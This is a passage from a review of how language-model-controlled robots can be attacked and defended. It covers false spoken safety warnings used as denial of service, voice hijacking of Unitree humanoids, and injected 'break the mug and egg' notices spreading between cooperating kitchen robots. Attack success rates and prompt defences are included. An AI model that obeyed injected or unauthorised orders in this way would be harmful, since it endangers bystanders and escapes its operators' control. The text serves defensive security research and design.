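With no defence, the policy receives the picture and the syllable "ksh", which names no task. The picture resembles many demonstrations that began with the arm reaching for a cup, so the arm reaches for the cup. If the policy responded to "ksh" as π0.5 did to "xxx", it would complete some unrequested task about 87% of the time. Anyone pouring coffee into the cup at that moment could get burned.

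The interlock makes no difference, because "ksh" is text and therefore counts as a command.

With the gate, the policy plans one chunk for "ksh" and one for empty text. Both reach for the cup in nearly the same way. If the distance between the chunks is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.2, the arm doesn't move. When the operator then says "open the drawer", the two chunks move the arm in different directions, the distance rises to perhaps 2.7, and the robot obeys.

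But if she says "put the cup on the plate", both chunks may reach for the cup again, and the gate may block her order. Saying it louder won't help much, because speech recognition has already got the words right.

### Training the policy to wait

Jang and colleagues also tried to fill the gap in the training data. They retrained GR00T with about 15% of the orders replaced by empty text, neutral sentences or random letters, and made holding still the correct response to these replacements. They trained three copies that differed only in their random seed.

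In 1,800 episodes where the command was empty, "do something" or "xxx", the three copies completed no tasks, and they touched nothing in at least 98% of episodes. They still followed normal and reworded commands about as well as before. This is good evidence that the missing examples were a large part of the problem.

The arm still tended to drift because the policy kept producing tiny movements that added up. Depending on the input, the best copy stayed within the 5-centimetre limit in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, and the worst in 1% to 57%. A developer would have to test each newly trained copy, even if the training method hadn't changed.

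The retraining also didn't help with orders for absent objects. All three copies started moving every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like an order, but "pick up the ketchup" looks like an order even when there is no ketchup. The robot also needs to check that the object is there. VoiceGuard, the wheelchair-mounted arm's checking system, keeps the arm still unless its camera can see the requested object.

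## False safety warnings spoken to a robot

If a bystander shouts that there is a child behind a moving robot, the robot should stop. Anyone who wants to stop the robot can therefore shout the same thing when there is no child. The defences against empty and meaningless commands don't help here, because a warning is clear speech that ought to change what the robot does.

Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied this problem in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*. A denial-of-service attack makes a computer system unavailable to its users. An attacker can do this to a robot with a few plausible words, without persuading it to break its rules, because the robot is supposed to stop when it hears a safety warning.

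### How the test worked

Steinberg and Gal simulated a home robot controlled by a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text. In each trial, the model received a picture of a room and a simulated log of what the robot's microphone had picked up. It then chose the robot's next action from about 25 options, such as picking something up, stopping or alerting a person. An image generator produced the pictures, which showed kitchens, bedrooms, stairs and other parts of a home from about half a metre above the floor.

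The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, and two open models, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They used 15 very short warnings. Eight were orders to stop, in English or Chinese, and seven reported a hazard. A warning could appear in the audio log, attributed to either an unknown speaker or a verified operator, or in the operator's text message.

They also varied the prompt, the written instructions given to the model in advance. One prompt described a helpful home robot. Six others added a defence, such as an instruction to ignore the audio log or to check each warning against the camera. Most tests scored one decision at a time, and the attack success rate was the share of trials in which the model chose to stop.

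The test gave the models the warnings as text. It involved no audio, speech recognition or robot movement, so it can't show how long a real robot would stand still or whether anyone would get hurt. The four models were not the strongest available, but they are a reasonable choice because a robot needs quick answers. For example, the planner of the wheeled humanoid Pixel is Gemini 3.5 Flash, a later model in the same line as one of the four.

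### Why the success rate ranges from 2% to 98%

Averaged over many warnings and all the prompts, the attack success rate was between 8.1% and 14.1% when the warning appeared in the audio log. It was between 2.2% and 4.4% when the same words appeared in the operator's text message. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the rates differ because the models treat the audio log like a sensor reading, and so as evidence about the room.

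Yet Gemini stopped in 98.3% of trials after three different warnings. The results for Qwen show how the averages hide such high rates:

| Trials counted | Share in which Qwen stopped |
|---|---|
| All warnings, all seven prompts | 13.8% |
| All warnings, no defence in the prompt | 28.2% |
| The five most effective warnings, no defence in the prompt | 84.0% |
| Two different warnings from the six most effective | 90.0% |

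The low averages include weak warnings and prompts that tell the model to be suspicious. A hostile agent can choose what to say, so the higher figures are a better guide to how an undefended robot would respond to a deliberate attack. The averages would be a fair guide if warnings occurred at random. Without a warning, the undefended models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials, so the warnings caused the stops.

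The researchers also ran four-turn conversations in which each model could refer to its earlier answers. Qwen stopped in 87.0% of the turns with a warning, and InternVL in 78.2%. For single decisions, the figures were 28.2% and 17.6%. Steinberg and Gal conclude that earlier talk of danger makes a model more likely to stop.

The choice of warnings could explain much of the difference for Qwen, which already stopped in 84.0% of single decisions with the five most effective warnings. GPT-5-Nano stopped in 70.4% of single decisions with those five warnings, but in 24.2% of the conversation turns. Unless both tests used the same warnings, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation.

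### Different warnings and repeated ones

A single strong warning stopped the four models in 38% to 74% of trials. Three different warnings stopped them in 79% to 98% of trials, while the same warning repeated three times stopped them in 29% to 80%. For three of the four models, repetition was less effective than a single warning.

Steinberg and Gal's explanation is that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. This is usually sensible. If $H$ is a real hazard and each warning $w$ is $k$ times as likely when the hazard is real as when it isn't, two independent warnings change the odds as follows:

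$$\frac{P(H \mid w_1, w_2)}{P(\text{no } H \mid w_1, w_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{no } H)} \times k \times k$$

Suppose real hazards are present one time in 1,000, and a warning is $k = 50$ times as likely when a hazard is present as when none is. One warning raises the probability of a hazard to about 5%, and two independent warnings raise it to about 71%. But if both came from the same loudspeaker, the second adds almost no evidence, so the probability should stay near 5%. A transcript doesn't show where the words came from, so it doesn't give the model enough information to choose between these calculations.

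The models' written reasoning partly fits this account. When a model stopped after two different warnings, it mentioned more than one type of signal 63.0% of the time, compared with 46.1% after a repeated warning. However, a model's stated reasons may not have driven its choice, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis.

Another possibility is that a set of different warnings is more likely to include one that the model responds to strongly. To test this, the researchers compared sets containing only orders to stop with sets that also included a hazard report. With two warnings, the models stopped in 28.0% of trials for orders alone and 31.3% for mixed sets. With three, they stopped in 37.6% and 45.3%. The models stopped more often with mixed sets, as the corroboration account predicts, but a gap of three to eight points doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

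The results also suggest that the models sometimes compared a warning with what the camera showed. Reports of an overheating motor, which a camera can't check, stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials, compared with 2.4% for reports of a spill, which a camera often can check. The pattern is not consistent, though. Reports of a gas leak, which is invisible, caused slightly fewer full stops than reports of smoke (5.0% versus 5.8%).

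### Robots that keep running but stop working

Counting only full stops makes some defences look better than they are, so Steinberg and Gal also report a disruption success rate, the share of trials in which the model stopped the robot, raised a false alarm with a person, or used its turn to acknowledge the warning and wait. The gas-leak report, for example, caused a full stop in 5.0% of trials but some kind of disruption in 59.0%.

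With the five most effective warnings, the average rate of full stops across the four models depended heavily on the prompt:

| What the prompt told the model | Average rate of full stops |
|---|---|
| Nothing about false warnings | 67.6% |
| Obey only the registered operator's voice | 57.8% |
| Check warnings against the camera | 30.6% |
| Be careful and alert the operator instead of stopping | 24.2% |
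| Work through a list of checks before stopping | 22.0% |
| Ignore the audio log | 11.7% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1% |

Some failures don't show in the averages. The instruction about the operator's voice raised Qwen's rate from 84.0% to 94.0%, perhaps because a model that receives only text can't compare voices. The instruction to check the camera raised InternVL's rate from 45.0% to 71.0%.

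The instruction to ignore the audio log looks like one of the best defences until false alarms and acknowledgements are included:

| Model | Full stops, no defence | Full stops, told to ignore audio | Any disruption, told to ignore audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% |

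Qwen replied in 88.0% of its trials that it had noted the warning and would not act on it. The robot obeyed the instruction but spent its turn talking instead of working. Gemini avoided this in single decisions, but with this prompt even its disruption rate was 30.7% in the four-turn conversations.

Qwen also gave acknowledgements when there was no warning. Steinberg and Gal subtract disruptions that occurred without a warning and report a net effect of 31.5 percentage points for this prompt. That would mean Qwen disrupted its work in about two-thirds of trials without a warning. Elsewhere they report acknowledgements in 5% to 25% of such trials, so the figures probably come from different sets of trials. Either way, 98.0% overstates the effect of the warnings.

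The measure also gives very different outcomes the same score. A robot that loses one turn to an acknowledgement can continue on the next. If one decision in ten includes a false warning and the model wastes 98% of those decisions, the robot loses about a tenth of its working time, unless the interruption ruins the job. One of the prompts also tells the model to alert the operator when a warning is doubtful, so following instructions counts against it. But an operator who receives false alarms all day may start to ignore them.

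### A rule that stops false warnings also misses true ones

Suppose a visitor sees a child crawl behind the robot and shouts a warning. A prankster could shout the same words, and the robot's front camera would show an empty floor in both cases. A rule that uses only the transcript and the front camera image can't distinguish the real warning from the prank.

When instructed to ignore the audio log, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%. The rule that waits for three warnings could also miss genuine hazards, because a frightened visitor may shout only once. It also gives little protection against someone determined to stop the robot, who can keep giving false warnings.

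Latif and colleagues, whose work on voice agents covers accidental commands, list following a bystander's commands as a main risk for robots that act on speech. They list false alarms and missed events as risks for systems that listen for alarms. A household robot that listens for spoken warnings does both, so it has all of these risks.

Suppose a robot hears 100 warnings, of which two are true. It loses 1 point for each needless stop and 500 for each missed hazard. A robot that stops for every warning loses 98 points, while one that ignores them all loses 1,000.

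| | Trusting rule | Distrusting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 true warnings | Stops both times: 0 points | Misses both hazards: 1,000 points |
| 98 false warnings | Stops needlessly 98 times: 98 points | Keeps working: 0 points |
| Total cost | 98 points | 1,000 points |

A compromise doesn't help if the robot can't tell the warnings apart. Let $s$ be the share of warnings it obeys, $n_T$ and $n_F$ the numbers of true and false warnings, $M$ the cost of a missed hazard and $C$ the cost of a needless stop. The total cost is

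$$(1-s)\,n_T M + s\,n_F C$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so the robot always loses the fewest points by obeying either every warning or none. In the example, obeying every warning loses about a tenth as many points as obeying none. But a hostile agent controls $n_F$, the number of false warnings. If $n_F$ rises to 2,000, obeying every warning loses 2,000 points, while obeying none still loses 1,000. An owner might then reasonably tell the robot to ignore warnings, and it would keep moving the next time a child was behind it.

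Making the model less cautious in general doesn't solve the problem either. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen with its safety training removed. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, almost the same as the original's 13.8%, and it often disrupted its own work even when there was no warning. The model seems to stop because it generally follows instructions, though this evidence comes from only one model.

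### Keeping commands and warnings apart

Steinberg and Gal recommend treating everything the microphone picks up as untrusted. The operator's commands would come through a separate channel, and the robot would verify hazards without using the language model that plans its actions. They did not build or test such a system.

A separate channel is easiest to secure if it doesn't depend on understanding the conversation in the room. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hearing speech correctly doesn't establish who said it, whom they were addressing or whether they had authority. Working out the addressee is particularly hard. *BEARING* (2026) tested methods for doing this on recordings of group conversations, and they were right about 50% to 60% of the time, compared with 47.2% for always answering that the speaker was addressing the whole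 group. The people in those recordings were not talking to a robot, so a wake word might make the task easier. With an app or a button, the robot doesn't have to work out who is being addressed.

However, this channel protects commands much better than warnings. The visitor who sees the child doesn't have the operator's app. If the robot ignores everyone except the operator, it applies the distrusting rule to the people most likely to notice a hazard. It should check a visitor's warning but not let the visitor give it a new job.

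*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a system in which speech in the room can inform the robot's plan but can't change the task that the operator approved. A separate safety check decides whether each movement is safe. The paper describes repeated false warnings as a form of attack, but they weren't among the six kinds of attack in its live tests. The tests show that the system can block unauthorised changes to a task, which is a different problem from deciding whether an emergency is real.

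The researchers' design lets the operator approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or returning to a safe place. Each action needs a condition that the robot can measure. In an early test, the researchers allowed the robot to return to its base but forgot to require a low battery reading, so the system accepted an unnecessary return. Once they added the condition, it rejected the same action. A spoken claim that the battery was nearly empty would then have no effect unless the reading was also low.

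Checking warnings with sensors avoids the trade-off because the robot can then treat true and false warnings differently. Suppose a check confirms 95% of true warnings in the earlier example and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. The expected loss for the original 100 warnings is about 55 points, 50 from missed hazards and 5 from needless stops. With 2,000 false warnings it is 150 points, far less than under either simple rule. These error rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out any penalty for checking, but even a fairly imperfect sensor can greatly reduce the expected loss.

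To check a spoken warning, a robot needs a sensor that measures the hazard described. A temperature sensor can check a claim that a motor is overheating, but an ordinary camera is little use for detecting a gas leak. Sensor readings can also mislead the robot. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, found that a model controlling a simulated robot also halted when it received fabricated distance readings. Authenticating messages between the robot's programs would prevent this.

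People's warnings are most valuable where the robot can't see. The front camera can't show a child behind the robot, so an empty picture from it is not evidence that a warning about the child is false. The robot should first check whether its sensors could have detected the hazard. If they couldn't, it has to look somewhere else or ask someone.

*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) offers a rule for whether a robot in such cases should accept a person's claim, reject it, check it or ask for clarification. The robot can gather more evidence before it decides, but the researchers count the extra steps and questions as drawbacks. They tested the rule on people's corrections in a text simulation, where looking again is safer than it would be beside a real child.

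*Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a group of robots that receives a possibly false report of obstacles. Some robots inspect the reported area, others take a temporary detour, and those whose routes need no immediate change carry on. A single household robot could slow down while it turns its camera toward the reported hazard.

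The language model alone should not control how the robot responds to a spoken warning. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for models that direct a humanoid near people, found that most of the four models it tested failed to work out the correct reduced speed. It recommends that ordinary software enforce safety rules with clear triggers and limit how long a model can loop through actions. Such a limit could also stop a robot from acknowledging warnings indefinitely, provided the robot then returned to its task with the hazard check still on.

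A check made just before commands reach the motors would come too late to prevent some disruptions. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that covers Steinberg and Gal's study, warns that a robot may already be unavailable by the time such a check detects a problem. It recommends also tracking where information came from and checking the plan itself. No later test appears to have played false warnings to a moving robot with these defences in place, so it is unclear how quickly a robot could check a warning and resume work. If the warning is that a child is behind the robot, the robot must slow down before the check is finished, in a way that is safe for its body and whatever it is carrying.

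## Commands from people and machines without authority

In December 2025, the security company DARKNAVY showed that a stranger could take over a humanoid robot by talking to it. According to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, a summary of press reports, the robot then passed the attack by short-range radio to a second robot that had no network connection, and within minutes DARKNAVY controlled both. On the researchers' order, a robot walked up to a mannequin on stage and hit it. The attack let them direct the robot's actions, whereas a false warning shouted at a robot can usually only stop it from working.

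### What DARKNAVY showed and what Unitree has fixed

*Skynet Starter Kit*, a conference talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao, describes DARKNAVY's work on robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. With one spoken or typed sentence, the researchers got the robot's language model to run commands on the robot's computer with full administrator rights. By combining this attack with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, they could take over any Unitree G1 connected to the internet.

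The evidence about the second robot is weaker. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* also reports that hijacked robots at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, spread attacks to others. But Qu and colleagues present the voice attack and the wireless attacks as separate findings, so it is unclear whether a single sentence caused both the first hijacking and the spread to other robots.

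*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes the takeover of a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its official controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

Unitree does not appear to have published a response to the voice demonstration. It did respond to another DARKNAVY finding, a weakness in the radio link to the G1's remote control. heise's *39C3* reports that Unitree can fix this weakness only in its next generation of hardware. The researchers estimate that Unitree has already sold over 50,000 G1s.

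On 29 September 2025, Unitree issued a statement about an earlier Bluetooth flaw. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes the company as saying that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain full control of a G1 model, one of them starting over Bluetooth. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree had closed a related gap in its cloud service in July, but that there was no confirmed software release fixing either flaw. Laflamme also got one hijacked robot to attack another automatically. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), he tried this with only two robots in one room, so the test gives little indication of how far such an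 attack would spread in a warehouse.

The voice attack was so serious because the software that interpreted speech could also run administrator commands. A robot's language model has to choose among movements, which doesn't require permission to change the operating system. If Unitree had withheld administrator rights, an attacker could still have talked the robot into an unwanted movement, but could not have gained control of the whole robot this way. An unwanted movement can still hurt someone, and Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes how researchers got robots' language models to accept harmful orders.

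### False orders among cooperating robots

A false order can also spread between robots without anyone breaking into their computers. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated up to three robots in a kitchen. In most tests the robots had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge, and the language model GPT-4o-mini planned for the whole team.

The false order was usually to break a mug and an egg. The researchers put it either in the job description or among one robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice on the counter. They inserted the text directly, whereas a real robot would have to read the notice with a camera and might sometimes misread it, which would make it a little harder to fool.

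The first test used a robot working alone. In 44 of 80 runs, it followed the false order at least in part and failed to do its real job. It ignored the false order and finished the job in only 6 runs.

A longer false order, with four steps that ended with a knife in the microwave, worked less well. When the order came as an observation, the robot completed 15% of the steps on average, compared with 63% for the shorter order. When it came in the job description, the robot completed 45% of the steps in the longer order and 57% in the shorter one. Access to the job description is especially dangerous because a hostile agent can use it for more complicated orders.

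The researchers then put the false notice in only one robot's observations and counted how often the others acted on it. They ran each condition five times.

| Robot that received the notice | Other robots that acted on it |
|---|---|
| First of two | The second, in 5 of 5 runs |
| Second of two | The first, in 0 of 5 runs |
| First of three | The second in 3 of 5 runs, and the third in 3 of 5 |
| Third of three | Neither of the others in any run |

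The order spread because the system planned every robot's next action in a single call to the language model, so the text the model used to plan for one robot included the notice that the other had "read".

The order may have spread only forward because the model tends to give an extra job to a robot later in the list. When both robots received the notice, the second made an average of 7.2 attempts at the harmful actions, compared with 2.4 for the first. Nagaraja and colleagues think the model had already chosen the first robot's action before it reached the second robot's notice, but that can't be quite right, because a language model processes its whole input before it writes any action.

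The researchers advise designers to put robots that handle untrusted text at the end of the list. This is easy to do, but the advice rests on a few runs with one model, so designers should test it before relying on it.

In 13 of the 30 runs in which a robot team was attacked, the robots obeyed the false order and also finished the real job, so a supervisor who checked only the fridge would find nothing wrong. When the first robot received the false order, the second usually did most of the damage. An investigator who relied on a record of which robot broke the egg would therefore look at the wrong one, so the record also needs to include the source of each instruction.

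### Separate planning and shared memory

The researchers' main defence was to plan each robot's actions in a separate call that contained only that robot's observations. In two earlier tests with a shared call, the second robot acted on the first one's notice in 8 of 10 runs. With separate calls, it never did so in ten runs, five with two robots and five with three. With only ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, but the drop from 8 in 10 is large enough to suggest that the defence works.

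Separate calls don't protect the robot that received the notice. With separate calls, it attempted the harmful actions 4.4 times per run, up from 0.8 when it left most of the damage to its partner.

The robots still shared a memory of what they had seen. The researchers wrote a more elaborate false notice, and the first robot copied its claims into that memory in all five runs. The claims then appeared in the second robot's written reasoning in four runs, and in one of these the second robot broke the egg.

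The robot did so only after putting the food away, because the original job description had kept it on task until then. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore suggest protecting the job description from changes and ending the session as soon as the job is done. Both measures seem easy to adopt, though the researchers didn't test either as a defence. They also didn't test giving robots separate memories, which would block this route but also prevent robots from telling each other where the tomato is.

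### Authenticated devices and signed messages

A robot can check who sent a digital command by requiring a signature. The sender's device combines the command $m$ with a counter $n$ and uses a secret key $k$ to calculate a signature $\sigma$:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k(m, n)$$

The robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. It accepts the command only if the signature is valid and $n$ is higher than in the last command it accepted from that device. The robot therefore rejects a command that someone changed from "room 8" to "room 12" on the way, because the signature no longer matches, and a valid command that someone recorded and sent again the next day, because the counter $n$ is too low.

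A key keeps out unauthorised commands only while it stays secret. According to IEEE Spectrum, Unitree's robots encrypted their Bluetooth set-up messages, but with keys built into the robots' software, and a researcher published those keys in July 2025. Anyone who had them could pass as an authorised user. Each device should have its own key, so that a hospital that loses a tablet can cancel that tablet's key without replacing the others.

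Software updates need signatures even more than commands do, because an update can replace the program that checks the commands. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the official US database of software flaws, describes a flaw that could let someone alter Unitree's updates, which the robots might then accept as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect all of the company's current products in February 2026, but the entry notes that nobody had publicly documented a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

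A valid signature identifies only the device. A thief can send orders from a stolen tablet, and a hijacked robot can sign false orders with its own key. A robot that receives signed orders still needs a rule about what each sender may ask for.

### Recognising and locating the speaker

Signatures don't help when someone speaks to the robot directly. Speaker verification software turns a voice into a list of numbers $e$ and compares it with a list $e_0$ made earlier from the operator's voice. It accepts the speaker if the similarity is high enough:

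$$s(e, e_0) \ge \tau$$

A higher $\tau$ also causes more false rejects, as with the confidence thresholds for speech recognition. The operator may fail the check when she has a cold, or when she shouts because something is going wrong.

A good recording of the operator's voice can pass a voice check, and so can a synthetic copy, which can include words she never said. The robot could ask the speaker to repeat a few random words, which would defeat a simple recording but not software that imitates her voice in real time.

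Error rates for speaker verification on working robots are hard to find. Rates measured on quiet recordings would be a poor guide, because distance, motor noise and other people's speech change what the microphone picks up. A hospital would have to measure the error rates on its own wards and include recorded and synthetic voices in the test.

A button is often simpler than recognising a speaker's voice. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends an optional press-to-talk mode for critical requests, together with software that separates speakers so that the robot can ignore irrelevant sound. If the button is on a nurse's badge and the badge signs its messages, the robot can also identify whose badge it is, but not who is wearing it.

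A robot can also work out where a voice is coming from. *Lend me an Ear* (2026) describes a robot arm that uses several microphones to find the direction of speech, turns toward it and then looks for a face. In tests with speech from one loudspeaker and noise from another, the arm located the speech every time but one. The system was meant to get clearer recordings, not to check a speaker's authority. Location alone would not be enough to check authority, since the voice the arm found in these tests came from a loudspeaker.

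Location is more useful when the robot combines it with another signal. If a nurse's badge is at the desk but her voice is coming from a chair in the corridor, the robot has good reason to refuse the command.

If two checks make independent errors, requiring both cuts false accepts sharply but adds to false rejects. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be their false accept rates and $r_1$ and $r_2$ their false reject rates. Together they give

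$$f = f_1 f_2 \qquad\qquad r = 1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2) \approx r_1 + r_2$$

The approximation holds when both false reject rates are small. The independence assumption is doubtful against a hostile agent, because someone who planned ahead to steal a badge may also have recorded its owner.

### A visitor and a medicine delivery

Permissions determine what each person or machine may ask the robot to do. A hospital might use these for a robot that delivers medicine:

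| Request | Visitor | Ward nurse with a badge | Another robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give directions | Yes | Yes | No need |
| Change the destination | No | Yes | No |
| Open the medicine drawer | No | Yes | No |
| Stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start again after a stop | No | Yes | No |

A robot is taking medicine to room 8 when a visitor asks where the lift is. It can answer without knowing who she is, because anyone may ask for directions. She then says "take that to room 12 instead". The robot recognises this as a request to change the destination, finds no badge, says that only ward staff can do that, and continues to room 8.

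If the robot treats everyone without a badge as a visitor, it doesn't have to identify most of the people it meets. This will inconvenience a doctor who has left her badge upstairs, but she can ask a nurse to give the command.

Some requests don't fit into the table. If the visitor says "my mother has moved to room 12", she is giving information that may be true, so the robot should pass it on to the ward staff and let them decide. If she asks the robot to *show* her to the lift, she is still asking for directions, but the robot would have to take the medicine with it. Permission should therefore depend on how the request would affect the current job. The robot may tell her the way but not leave its route.

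"Stop" is harder to handle than other commands because everyone must be allowed to give it. If the robot has run over the visitor's foot, she can't be expected to find someone with a badge before it will stop. But this also lets anyone obstruct the robot, as with false warnings. Under the rules in the table, a bored teenager could shout "stop" once and keep the medicine in the corridor until a nurse arrived.

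The hospital could let the robot restart by itself once its sensors show that nobody is touching it or in its way. If each stop lasts 20 seconds and the teenager shouts once a minute, the robot loses a third of its time, and a six-minute delivery takes nine minutes. That delay is acceptable for most medicines, and the robot can call a nurse after the second shout. But if the sensors can't detect a trapped foot, the robot should wait for the nurse, even though this makes it easier to obstruct.

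An authorized order can still be unsafe. A nurse may be allowed to send the robot to room 12 but give the order when turning would tip the robot over.

### Treating messages from machines as information

A hospital delivery robot receives messages from lifts, doors and other robots as well as from people. It can use the message "the lift is out of service" to plan another route. But if another robot sends "deliver to room 12", the delivery robot should not change its destination, even if the message has a valid signature. Only the hospital's scheduling system and authorised staff should be able to change the destination.

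Telling a language model which text is information and which is an order helps only a little. In the kitchen tests, the robot working alone completed 20% of a plainly worded false order when it came as an observation and 50% when it was in the job description. With three more persuasive wordings, the gap was at most 10 percentage points. The model still has to keep the two kinds of text apart, and a hostile agent can write text to confuse it.

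A separate program with fixed rules should therefore compare each planned action with the approved job, as *AuthGuard-R* does for speech. Putting food in a fridge doesn't involve breaking a mug, so such a program could have blocked that action. The system Nagaraja and colleagues tested had no such check, and the simulator carried out nearly every harmful action the model attempted.

This check has to cover objects and places as well as movements. A robot makes much the same movement whether it leaves medicine in the right room or the wrong one, so a list of permitted movements wouldn't catch the mistake.

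### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and, from 20 January 2027, requires new machinery in the EU to be protected against such interference.

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation, "protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to design a machine so that connecting another device to it, directly or remotely, "does not lead to a hazardous situation". This wording is quoted in *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, a notice from the machinery safety company IBF Solutions.

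According to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, manufacturers must also protect the hardware that carries signals, and the software and data on which compliance depends, against accidental or intentional corruption. They must design the machine so that a cyberattack does not make it dangerous. The misuse they must foresee includes malicious acts by third parties.

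Section 1.1.9 seems clearly to cover a takeover through Bluetooth or a false message from another robot, since both involve a connected device. A stranger's voice fits that wording less well, but the duty to foresee malicious acts probably covers it. Neither summary mentions a required method, such as speaker verification or signed commands, so manufacturers will depend on technical standards for the details. In a position paper that IBF Solutions summarises, several manufacturers' associations argued that the standards would not be available until the end of 2026, a few weeks before the rules apply.

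Partly for this reason, the associations used CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) to ask the European Commission to postpone the security requirements to December 2027, when manufacturers must also comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. They estimated that compliance would cost more than a million euros per platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation had already opposed a delay, arguing that manufacturers have known about the hazards of remote access since the 2006 directive.

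The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 but did not change the date it starts to apply, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Under the amendment, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems in machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Machines placed on the market before 20 January 2027 can still be sold under the old directive, so a hospital that buys a robot in the months after that date should ask which rules it meets.

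## Commands chosen to exploit the robot's current state

The command "open your hand" is safe when a robot's gripper is empty, but obeying it can burn someone if the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil. A hostile agent watching the robot can wait until then to give the command. Voice checks and signed commands keep many hostile agents out, but someone with a stolen badge may get past them. The robot then has to recognize that an ordinary command is dangerous in its current state.

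### Harmful now, harmless most of the time

Let $h(s, c)$ be the probability of harm if the robot follows command $c$ in state $s$. A state-aware hostile command is one that a hostile agent picks because

$$h(s_{\text{now}}, c) \text{ is high, although } \mathbb{E}_s[h(s, c)] \text{ is low}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over the states in which the robot normally receives commands. An operator who gives the same command by accident does the same damage, so a check of the robot's state protects against both.

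An order such as "put the knife in the microwave" is harmful in any state, so a designer can block it with a list of forbidden actions. "Open your hand" can't go on that list, because the robot needs the command many times a day.

The skill an attacker needs depends on the harm. Anyone can see that a robot is holding a pan, but making a robot fall may require much finer timing, because a walking robot is less stable at some points in its stride than at others. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, suggests that security rules should take the phase of the stride into account.

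### Why an average says little about the worst command

Suppose a robot has $n$ commands and testers choose among them at random. They measure the average risk $A$. A hostile agent who always picks the worst command for the current state achieves a higher risk, $W$:

$$A = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_c h(s,c)\right] \qquad\qquad W = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_c h(s,c)\right] \qquad\qquad A \le W \le nA$$

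The last inequality holds because the largest of several risks can't exceed their sum. If a robot with eight commands falls in 1% of random tests, the worst command could make it fall in 1% to 8% of cases. With 100 commands, the upper limit is 100%, so the average no longer limits how high the worst command's risk could be.

An agent who also chooses when to give the command can cause more harm than $W$, because $W$ averages over the robot's states. In the emergency-stop study by Long and colleagues, for example, stops usually succeeded but failed every time on the most dangerous motions.

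Running more random tests is a slow way to find such cases. If one in 100,000 combinations of state and command causes a fall, 1,000 random trials have only about a 1% chance of including one. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* makes a similar criticism of how researchers train four-legged robots to withstand pushes. Pushes drawn from a fixed distribution do not depend on the robot's current state, so they seldom include the most destabilising one. The conflicting commands in the Cassie tests have the same weakness.

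### Adversarial tests of walking robots

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained an adversary program to make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, fall. They began in simulation with a simple walking policy and let the adversary push the robot's body with limited force. Standard push tests within the same limits caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time. The adversary used pushes rather than commands, but the result shows that an average over standard tests can miss the disturbances that reliably make a robot fall.

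The second policy was much tougher, and had helped a team win a robotics competition in underground terrain. This time the adversary could change the robot's speed commands, apply small forces to its feet and add errors to its orientation estimate. None of these alone made the robot fall, but any two together did. On the real robot, commands combined with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees made it lose its balance, and the researchers stopped the test before the robot hit the floor. With errors of at most 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot.

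Commands alone failed, which is encouraging, but the test limited how quickly they could change. Going from full speed backward to full speed forward, a change of 1 metre a second, took at least 0.4 seconds. Cassie's target speed, by contrast, could jump from one time step to the next. The result therefore supports limiting how fast commands can change, but it gives little reason to trust a robot that has no such limit.

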